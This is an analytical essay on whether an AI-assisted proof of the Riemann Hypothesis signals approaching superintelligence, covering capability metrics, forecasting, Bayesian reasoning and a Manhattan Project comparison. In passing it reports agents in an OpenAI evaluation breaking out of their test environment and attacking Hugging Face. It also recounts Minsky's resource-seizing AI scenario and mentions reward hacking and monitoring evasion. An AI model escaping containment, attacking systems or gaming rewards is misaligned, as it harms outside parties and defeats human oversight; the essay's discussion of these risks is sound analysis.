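METR measures AI models in time rather than percentages. It asks human experts to complete software tasks and records how long they take. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human time as the task's difficulty. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes.

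*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time, according to METR's measurements. This provides information about reliability that the Riemann proof can't. The time horizons also agree fairly well with other evidence. Ho and colleagues computed ability scores without any data on task length and found that the scores explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons.

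METR can run out of long tasks, even though time horizons are measured in hours and in theory have no maximum. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and that the group has to build longer ones. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". When METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", it relied mainly on one programming challenge and on Anthropic's answers to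 a questionnaire and in an interview.

The time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a machine. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so steady doublings of the horizon don't necessarily mean steady progress.

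The Riemann Hypothesis can't be placed on METR's scale, because METR needs to know how long a task takes a person and no person had finished this one. If Masullo repairs his draft, his 12 years of work would provide a figure. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 24,000 hours, about 5,000 times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. This would not be the horizon of the model behind the proof, because a 24,000-hour horizon would mean success on half of all tasks that long, without help, and Alpöge's result is one success with a great deal of help.

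### Perplexity

On the day Wang posted his essay, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories track something more basic than success at tasks. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends measuring how well it does this with perplexity. OpenAI reports the logarithm, which researchers also call the pretraining loss:

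log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave the second, and so on through N tokens of text the model did not see in training. A lower score is better, and a model that was always certain and right would score 0.

OpenAI measures this on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the model gave the correct next token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent. That seems a tiny improvement given the mathematical ability that came with it.

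Perplexity has no set of questions that models can master, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has held up well while many benchmarks became obsolete. It must still have a limit, because nobody can predict every word of a text from the words before it, and Pachocki concedes that no one knows where that limit is. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, he also concedes that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare, that perplexity is far removed from tests anyone could act on, and that it leaves out progress after pretraining.

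Pachocki wants to use the measure as a brake. Laboratories would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the pretraining loss an excellent research tool but objects to it as the basis for a limit. His main complaint concerns reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as programming and receives rewards for success. Perplexity doesn't register it at all. The Chinese outlets 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, give the figures for four OpenAI models, with Anthropic's internal score for overall ability:

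| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same perplexity but differ by 22 points in ability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the same point about a longer period. Perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but anyone who used both would notice the difference in ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that openly available models progress at 52 percent of the normal speed when perplexity stays the same, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent.

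Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would behave under a limit. They could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong. Larsen and colleagues imagine, for example, an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and so is very bad at predicting text that contains it. Companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models learn to pursue rewards in unintended ways. He would track perplexity alongside ability after full training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are good reasons not to base a treaty on one number, but they matter less for measuring how fast pretraining is improving. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in response to OpenAI's and offered to collaborate on shared measures for pacing.

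People also can't tell from a falling perplexity what a model will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. OpenAI learned that 0.76 was enough for groundbreaking mathematics only when a model at that level started producing it. Solved problems contribute most to measurement by showing what a number on a smooth scale means in practice, at least for mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and people will have to test the models on problems to find out what those abilities are.

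## Whether a sign named in advance counts for more

Wang chose the Riemann proof as his evidence two days after it appeared. A marker is a single event that people take as the sign that AI has crossed a threshold. Anyone who picks a marker afterwards can choose whichever result suits their argument, and in autumn 2026 there were hundreds of AI results to choose from. A person who had named the marker years earlier could not have picked from those results.

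In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky calls the Riemann Hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and says that people had been naming it for three decades, more often than any other challenge. If he is right, Wang's choice was less arbitrary than its timing suggests. But a sign named in advance can still be unreliable. An astrologer can announce years ahead that a comet will bring war, and the comet will arrive whether or not a war does.

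### Who named it, and as what

Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, once suggested that a machine assigned to solve the Riemann Hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Yudkowsky (2001) discussed a version of this story in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. As the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* summarizes it, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. Williams recalls that Bostrom described much the same scenario in 2014.

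In these stories the hypothesis stands for any goal that sounds harmless and takes a lot of computing. Writers on AI risk more often make the same point with a machine that manufactures paperclips, and nobody would take an automated paperclip factory as a sign of superintelligence. The machine in Minsky's story also seizes the planet while the hypothesis is still too hard for it to prove.

Minsky's story did not come true in November. As Snider (2026) points out in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Claude did not hack into Harvard's mathematics department to look for someone else's solution. Snider agrees that the proof means very capable AI is close, but considers it good news for safety because AI could do superhuman research before it could act broadly in the world. One well-behaved project is weak evidence for that view, especially since agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke out of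 their test environment earlier in the year and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Andrew Sutherland came much closer to naming a marker. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* reports that at a Harvard workshop in October 2024, a journalist asked some mathematicians whether they really didn't care if a person or an AI solved the Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland replied that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". Two years later he was among the first to check Alpöge's files. But the journalist had just mentioned an open problem that came to mind, and Sutherland might have given the same answer about another one.

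Yudkowsky had also named a proof of the hypothesis as a dangerous threshold in an earlier post, which Snider reproduces. The problem appears again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher. According to SuperSummary, a fictional company in the book tests its new model by running it for 16 hours on 200,000 processors to work on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis.

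Surveys and milestone lists mostly used categories broader than the Riemann Hypothesis. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, any Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040 (*A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median forecast among 339 experts was 60 percent for 2040. The panel also forecast AI's share of electricity use and of working hours, so the question was about progress and did not suggest alarm. Thompson's 2024 list of signs of superintelligence included "first major mathematical conjecture resolved" without specifying which conjecture. The Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge settled in July, would arguably have qualified.

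Häggström looked for another early example and remembered the blogger Scott Alexander using the Riemann Hypothesis in a 2019 essay on the language model GPT-2. When he checked, he found that Alexander's example was P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Häggström corrected himself in print. Other people who remember someone's prediction about the Riemann Hypothesis may be making the same mistake.

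Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds in a weaker form. The hypothesis has been a stock example in writing about dangerous AI since at least 2001, and Yudkowsky and Sutherland both treated a proof as a warning before one existed. But Yudkowsky gives no count to support "most often", and the documented warnings about a proof, rather than an attempt at one, are few and mostly recent.

### Aaronson's "time to panic"

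In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) makes a related argument that doesn't depend on any one problem. He published it on 15 September, a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result and two months before the Riemann proof.

He writes that twenty years earlier, he and many others regarded an AI takeover in their lifetimes as science fiction. They said there would be plenty of warning, because AI agents would first break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and AI would solve major mathematical problems, even the Clay Millennium Problems. That would be "the time to panic". He says that even his most sceptical colleagues in academic computer science would gladly have endorsed this view.

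Aaronson is angriest at people who now deny having held it. He accuses them of a "neverending shell game" in which they say nobody ever doubted that AI could do the latest thing, promise to reconsider when it does something else, and then don't. He is sure that if someone had sent the news of September 2026 back to 2006, he would have called it the beginning of a singularity, meaning runaway progress driven by AI, and he thinks he has no right to change the standard now. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes how he reached the same verdict about the week of the Riemann proof in a post on 24 November. That evening, while Aaronson had friends to dinner, someone saw an announcement from OpenAI saying it had found the limit on how fast matrices (grids of numbers) can be multiplied, a problem more than 50 years old.

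*On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026) describes a conversation less than a week after the Riemann proof, in which a fellow researcher told Häggström that AI is incapable of genuine creativity because no AI has ever come up with a question as good as the Riemann Hypothesis. Häggström treats this as a textbook case of moving the goalposts. Marcus is a milder case. In September 2024, he accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann Hypothesis. After AI solved it with Alpöge's help, Marcus emphasized Alpöge's role.

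Aaronson's argument works well against anyone who agreed to the sign and now rejects it without giving a reason, but less well against someone who has one. He is reconstructing the opinion of a whole profession from memory, and a computer scientist who said "wake me up when AI solves a Millennium Problem" in 2006 may have meant only that it would never happen. People can also reasonably change their minds if they discover that they chose a bad sign. Posing good questions is a different skill from answering them, so Häggström's colleague may be right about what AI lacks, though he would be more convincing if he had said so before 20 November.

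### Chess and Go

People have been wrong about signs of this kind before. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and that it might tell its owner it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

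IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It searched about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing except play chess. Attention moved to Go, which has far too many possible moves for that sort of search. That same year, *The New York Times* suggested that a win over a human Go champion would show AI was starting to rival real intelligence. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016, but it could only play Go.

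Hofstadter named his sign 18 years in advance and said exactly what it would mean, so nobody can accuse him of choosing it to fit the outcome. He was wrong because he couldn't imagine how a machine without general intelligence could play chess that well. Similarly, a machine could be able to prove the Riemann Hypothesis without being superintelligent, even if we can't imagine how.

How much the sign counts depends partly on why people thought the problem required something special, and whether the proof supplied it. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution seems to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The Riemann proof does appear to contain a new connection, between Stepanov's method and theta lifts, whereas Deep Blue won at chess without the strategic understanding that people had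 thought essential. Williams cautions that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Even so, it is probably a better sign of mathematical creativity than Deep Blue's win was of intelligence. But Sutherland gave no reason, and Tao's has no bearing on whether the same system could practise medicine or run a company.

Aaronson draws nearly the opposite lesson from Go. He now sees AlphaGo as the "first rumblings" of the present change. AlphaGo learned partly by reinforcement learning, which companies now use to train language models, so its victory was some evidence of where AI was heading. A sceptic who said in 2016 that AlphaGo was not generally intelligent was right but could still have missed its importance. This favours Wang's word "arriving" over the claim that superintelligence is already here.

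### How unexpected the proof was

On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the central estimate for a solution of the Riemann Hypothesis was 2035 only days before Alpöge's announcement. In July it had been in the 2040s. Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier. Mowshowitz warns that many Metaculus users rarely update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026.

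Some of these forecasts also come from very few people. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) covers only solutions that an AI finds independently and that are published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, and together they gave more than a quarter of the probability to dates before 2030. In late 2025, forecasters on another question, isinlor's *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI?* (2020), put the chance at 38 percent.

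After the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium Problem would fall by the end of 2026. There was already some reason to go higher, because Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* had reported that September that OpenAI was close to a second one. People were surprised mainly by the date. At a seminar in September 2025, someone asked Häggström whether a human or an AI would solve the Riemann Hypothesis, and he picked AI.

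Claude's own estimate of 0.05 percent is far lower than these partly because it covers only 40 days. The 2035 forecast implied an even chance of a proof within nine years. If a proof was equally likely to turn up at any time, that works out to about 0.84 percent for any particular 40 days. Claude's estimate was still 17 times lower, although the question it answered was about one particular level of effort. The pessimism had some basis. In August an Anthropic team had told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, and it quickly gave up and turned to a related question, according to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*.

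### What Bayes' rule does with the proof

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the proof = odds before × P(proof if superintelligence is near) / P(proof if it is not)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the proof is if superintelligence is near than if it isn't. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

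Suppose someone starts with a 20 percent probability that superintelligence is near, or odds of 1 to 4. If the proof is ten times as likely if superintelligence is near as if it isn't, the odds become 10 to 4, and the probability rises to 10/14, or 71 percent. If the proof is only twice as likely, the odds become 2 to 4, and the probability rises to 33 percent.

| Probability before | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 10 |
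|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% |

Wang's supporters and critics can agree that the proof is correct, and even on the 20 percent, but still reach very different conclusions because they disagree about the ratio. Yudkowsky, who compares the proof to partly enriched uranium, expects the methods behind it to work on anything that can be tested. On that view, such a proof would hardly ever appear in a world where superintelligence is far off. Williams describes another possibility, in which AI models solve the toughest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. If most worlds without superintelligence look like that, the proof was likely to come anyway, and the ratio is close to 1. Only evidence from outside mathematics could settle which of them is right.

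How surprising the proof was doesn't settle the question either, because surprise depends on how likely the proof was overall. Suppose two forecasters both start with a 20 percent probability that superintelligence is near. The first thinks the proof had a 3 percent chance of appearing in those 40 days if superintelligence is near and a 0.3 percent chance if it isn't. The second puts those chances at 1.4 and 0.7 percent. Both would have given the proof a 0.84 percent chance overall, so it surprises them equally, but the first should now put the probability that superintelligence is near at 71 percent and the second at 33 percent.

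A surprised person can also conclude that the problem was easier than everyone thought, as someone suggested online within days. Soares agreed, but replied that it might then be time to worry that finding much more efficient AI algorithms is "easier than expected" too. That is a fair warning against using the explanation only where it is comforting, but it doesn't show that AI algorithms are in fact easier to find, since people may have misjudged the two problems for unrelated reasons. Mathematicians' shock is no better as evidence. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) suggests that its closest parallel may be what professional Go players went through after AlphaGo, which was a narrow system.

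By the same arithmetic, a sign counts for more if it was named in advance. Suppose there are 100 results impressive enough to cite, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of appearing in a given year if superintelligence is near and a 1 percent chance if it isn't. If a single result named beforehand appears, the ratio is 10. Someone willing to cite any of the hundred is almost certain to find one that year if superintelligence is near, but has a 63 percent chance of finding one even if it isn't. The ratio is then only about 1.6, which would raise a 20 percent probability that superintelligence is near to 28 percent.

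If people had named six results in advance, the ratio would still be about 8. So it hardly matters whether the Riemann Hypothesis was the most popular warning sign, as Yudkowsky says, or one of a few. But naming a sign in advance only preserves a ratio that was already high. Hofstadter presumably thought the ratio for chess was enormous, but it turned out to be close to 1.

### Why this result and not another

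Press accounts of Wang's essay quote no reason for choosing the Riemann Hypothesis over the other AI proofs of the season. He had plenty of alternatives. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, and Thompson between them describe several of these:

| Date in 2026 | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes, with an external force | The equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down in finite time |
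| October | Matrix multiplication | Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes roughly n^2.25 steps at most; the old record was about n^2.37 |
| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture | For many optimization problems, even slightly better approximate answers are very hard to compute |
| 16 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Computers can solve certain logic problems much faster than most experts believed |
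| 18 October | Local smoothing conjecture | Settles, in every dimension, several linked questions about how waves spread and concentrate |
| 23–24 November | VP ≠ VNP | An algebraic relative of P versus NP has the expected answer |

The last of these came too late for Wang's essay. OpenAI's models produced the others, and their Navier–Stokes result would have been a stronger example for Wang if he wanted to show what AI can do without an expert guide. Alpöge guided Claude for six weeks, whereas the mathematicians who coordinated OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort did not contribute as subject experts, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million (Aaronson puts it at $15 million or more).

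It was also messier. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*, noted on the day that the announcement came with some drama. Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, gave an account of their part in it that differed substantially from OpenAI's. Everyone agreed that the solution built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI had solved the problem only for a fluid under an external force, leaving the case without one open. The Unique Games Conjecture has no such complications, but few people outside computer science have heard of it. Wang was writing for a general audience two days after the proof of the far more famous Riemann Hypothesis, and that may be the whole reason he chose it.

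Yudkowsky has a better reason for treating the Riemann proof differently. He writes that before it, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easier for AI. OpenAI's October results raise that suspicion because its model made progress on only some of the problems it tried, and those were, almost by definition, the easier ones for it. Nobody had picked the Riemann Hypothesis for being easier for AI, since people were using it as an example long before any AI could attempt it.

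This removes much of the suspicion, but not all of it. Alpöge began working on the problem in October because OpenAI's Stepanov determinant gave him an opening. If the opening had been in another famous problem, he might have worked on that one instead, and commentators would have looked for people who had named it in advance. Several of the Millennium Problems are still unsolved, and the Riemann Hypothesis may be one of the easier ones for AI.

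P versus NP is the obvious next test. Häggström calls it the only worthy competitor to the Riemann Hypothesis as the foremost open problem, and Alexander had already used it in 2019. After the Riemann proof, the price on a prediction market implied a better than even chance that someone will resolve P versus NP before 2028, up from 5 percent a week earlier. Mowshowitz considers the jump an overreaction but thinks the old price was too low. Anyone who believes the Riemann proof was a poor sign of superintelligence can still say, before P versus NP is resolved, whether resolving it would be a better one.

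## The comparison with building the atomic bomb

Wang wrote that building an atomic bomb is "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann Hypothesis. He is roughly right about the ideas each required, but the ideas were a small part of what made the bomb hard. Most of the effort went into factories, materials and experiments, which a proof doesn't need.

### A ranking or a warning

Wang could be ranking the two achievements by intellectual difficulty, or warning that a system able to prove the Riemann Hypothesis can now do the easier and more dangerous task of building an atomic bomb.

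The context favours reading the comparison as a ranking. Wang had just called the proof the pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment and praised its "sheer intellectual might", and the remark about the bomb continues that praise. In the press excerpts, such as Sunil's, he mentions weapons only as one of several fields where he expected research to speed up. He does not say in any of them that AI could now design a nuclear weapon.

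Still, Wang could have chosen a more positive example of an enormous government project. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) pairs Alpöge's announcement with Ayn Rand's account of watching the launch of Apollo 11. Wang's essay is about losing control, so he may well have wanted the association with a weapon.

### How hard the ideas were

By 1940 the basic idea of the bomb was close to a homework problem, one that a good student can solve with methods already in the textbook. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found the first chemical evidence of fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had explained it within weeks.

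In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a memorandum of a few pages arguing that a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry was possible. Their argument relied on published physics and fairly simple calculations. They had time to think about uranium because security rules had kept them out of secret radar work. They also warned that the weapon would probably kill many civilians, and that the only effective defence would be the threat to use one in return.

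The Riemann Hypothesis had no such short route, as far as anyone knows. The proof needed a counterpart to derivatives for whole numbers, which mathematicians had lacked for decades. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) supports Wang's ranking, writing that AI has overtaken people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". But Yates is a mathematician, and a physicist might disagree.

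Some excellent physicists also failed at this problem. Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate, was the leading scientist in Germany's wartime uranium research. He was a prisoner in England when he heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, and at first he refused to believe it. About a week later he gave his fellow prisoners a broadly correct explanation of how such a bomb could work. Historians still argue about what he had understood during the war, but the prisoners' secretly recorded conversations suggest that he did not do the crucial calculation properly until he knew that someone had built a bomb.

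The dates are also a poor guide to the relative depth of the ideas. Riemann stated his conjecture in 1859, when nobody knew that atoms had nuclei, so nobody could have tried to build a bomb. Counting from the discovery of fission makes the physics look quick, but it leaves out the earlier decades of work on relativity, quantum theory and the neutron. Mathematicians also did not work steadily on the hypothesis throughout the 167 years. *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, May 2026) described a problem so intimidating that hardly anyone was working on it.

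Even with these corrections, the Riemann proof probably contains the deeper new idea, because Alpöge and Claude had to invent a method, while Frisch and Peierls mostly applied known physics to a question that others had overlooked or answered badly.

### Questions that only measurement could answer

The Riemann Hypothesis is a single question that reasoning alone could settle, whereas building the bomb raised hundreds of smaller questions, many of which couldn't be answered until someone had made a new material and measured it.

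Plutonium is the clearest example. Chemists at Berkeley first identified it in early 1941, but for a long time only traces were available. Physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had to plan around it anyway. When larger samples arrived from a reactor in 1944, measurements showed that one of the planned designs would not work, so Robert Oppenheimer, the director, had to reorganize the laboratory around another.

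A few weeks later the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, shut itself down within a day of starting up, which the physicists had not predicted. DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactor, had insisted on more spare capacity than the physicists thought necessary, and that capacity made it possible to get the reactor running again.

Alpöge and Claude could test a step in Lean and, if it failed, try another without having to wait for a shipment of metal. In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, the neuroscientist Neuroskeptic (2026) similarly distinguishes mathematical proof from "the empirical world of evidence, experiments, and data".

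The astrophysicist Adam Frank had raised a related doubt after OpenAI's October results. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, Frank (2026) calls those results an unqualified achievement but points out that people had given the models both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. The physicists at Los Alamos also had a well-defined problem and a good deal of earlier work, but they still needed plutonium to build the bomb.

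### Where the money and the people went

The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 and tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, just under three years later. At its peak, in June 1944, the project employed about 129,000 people, including about 84,500 construction workers and 40,500 plant operators.

By the end of 1945 it had cost about $1.89 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998), a history of American spending on nuclear weapons, breaks the bill down:

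| Part of the project | Cost in millions of 1940s dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium separation) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (design and assembly) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

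Los Alamos and all the other research accounted for less than 8 percent of the cost of the atomic bomb project. The ideas themselves cost even less, because that share includes what Los Alamos spent on buildings, equipment and tests.

The early theorists badly underestimated the cost of the factories. After the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, the British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to investigate the bomb. In July 1941 the committee correctly concluded that a bomb was feasible, and estimated that a uranium separation plant would cost about £5 million, then worth some $20 million. K-25, the Oak Ridge plant that used the committee's favoured method, cost $512 million. The two plants differed in size and purpose, but not by enough to explain a 25-fold difference in cost.

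Niels Bohr had a better sense of the scale. Before the war, he argued that making a bomb would mean turning a whole country into a factory. Edward Teller, who worked at Los Alamos, recalled that when Bohr saw the American project, he said the Americans had done exactly that.

The atomic bomb project also faced a shortage of copper, so the Treasury lent it about 14,700 tons of silver for the electrical windings at one of the Oak Ridge plants.

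General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had to coordinate the army, several universities and some of the country's largest companies. He built plants for competing separation methods at the same time because nobody knew which would work. He also had to house tens of thousands of workers in new towns and keep most of them from learning what they were making.

Alpöge had much less to organize, because nobody had to recruit or house a workforce to write the code. He and Claude produced 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more than people had ever written.

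The proof did depend on industrial plant in another way, since Claude needs data centres full of specialized chips. Anthropic has not published what the proof cost, but spending elsewhere in the industry gives a sense of scale. Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, as Lichtenberg reports it, is about four times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. That pays for a vast consumer business and much else, so it should not be read as the price of a theorem. Still, the "intellectual might" that Wang admires also required companies to build a great deal before a model could help with number theory.

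The best argument for Wang's ranking is that governments could get a bomb by ordering one, but nobody could get a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that way. Five countries had tested a bomb by the end of 1964, while a $1 million prize had not produced a proof in 26 years. However, no government had offered $35 billion for a proof.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how much of the difficulty of building an atomic bomb lay in the ideas. Four countries had nuclear weapons in early 1964, and officials worried about which would be next, the "Nth country". The laboratory asked young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb.

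David Dobson and David Pipkorn started in May 1964. Robert Selden later joined, and Pipkorn left. They could use only public information. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's weapons experts worked out what would have happened and sent back the result.

They finished in 1967, after about three person-years spread over nearly three years. They had deliberately chosen the harder of the two approaches used in 1945, and the laboratory's experts judged the design credible. The government released a heavily censored version of the report in 2003.

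This is strong evidence for Wang's view of the ideas, because three people with a library could reproduce, on paper, much of what the original designers had worked out. If employment on the Manhattan Project averaged only half its peak, the project took nearly 190,000 person-years, about 60,000 times as much work as the Livermore exercise.

The exercise was also much like homework. The participants knew that the problem had a solution, while Frisch and Peierls could only argue that it did. They could read two decades of published physics, including the US government's official account of the wartime project. They had doctorates in physics, and experts supplied their experimental results, which may sometimes have contained hints. With only three participants, the exercise is also weak evidence of how many other physicists could have done it.

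Above all, they didn't build anything. The exercise left out obtaining the nuclear material, which had taken most of the Manhattan Project's money, and the laboratory's experiments were only on paper. The exercise therefore supports Wang's claim about "building" a bomb only as far as designing one.

It also weakens the reading of his line as a warning about nuclear weapons. If capable newcomers could produce a credible design in the 1960s, an AI able to do the same would remove an obstacle that was already low. Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrate on controlling nuclear material and the plants that make it, and better theory does not help anyone evade those controls. The warning would be more serious in fields where ideas are the main obstacle and the equipment is cheap, most obviously cyberattacks and perhaps some biological research.

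Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison is about production instead of ideas. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he likens the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to 90 percent, but he fears that the "process line may generalize". This analogy is better than Wang's in one respect, because making the material was the expensive part of the bomb. But enriching uranium to 15 percent is the same kind of work as enriching it to 90 percent, whereas proving a theorem may be quite unlike other research.

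### Could greater intelligence have built it faster?

The Manhattan Project had a remarkable concentration of scientific talent but still needed years of construction to produce a bomb. This fits Wang's own list of what still holds AI back: know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Wang treats these as what is left once the hard part is over, but they were the hard part of building the bomb. They took most of the Manhattan Project's budget, and much of the work at K-25 was pipework.

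A supporter of Wang could answer that a sufficiently intelligent system would also shorten the physical steps. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a thought experiment in which a century of discoveries and technologies, including the atomic bomb, is compressed into a decade. At that rate, the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the first atomic test would shrink to about eight months.

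The history partly supports this reply. Nearly two and a half years passed between the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and the start of the Manhattan Project, and little of that time was spent on construction. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, locked the British findings in his safe, and his colleagues did not see them until a visiting physicist complained. With perfect foresight, Groves might also have saved a quarter of the budget, the $478 million he spent on an electromagnetic separation plant that the government largely shut down soon after the war.

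Better ideas can also make the plant itself smaller. Modern facilities that enrich uranium for power stations use a small fraction of the electricity that the wartime methods needed. South Africa's program, which built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s and later dismantled them, was far smaller than the Manhattan Project.

But people learned most of this by building things and running them. Groves backed several methods because nobody in 1942 could calculate which would succeed, and a brilliant adviser without the measurements would have had some of the same trouble. Briggs left the report in his safe because of politics and inattention, so he might have done the same with a cleverer one. Even a perfect design would still have had to be built.

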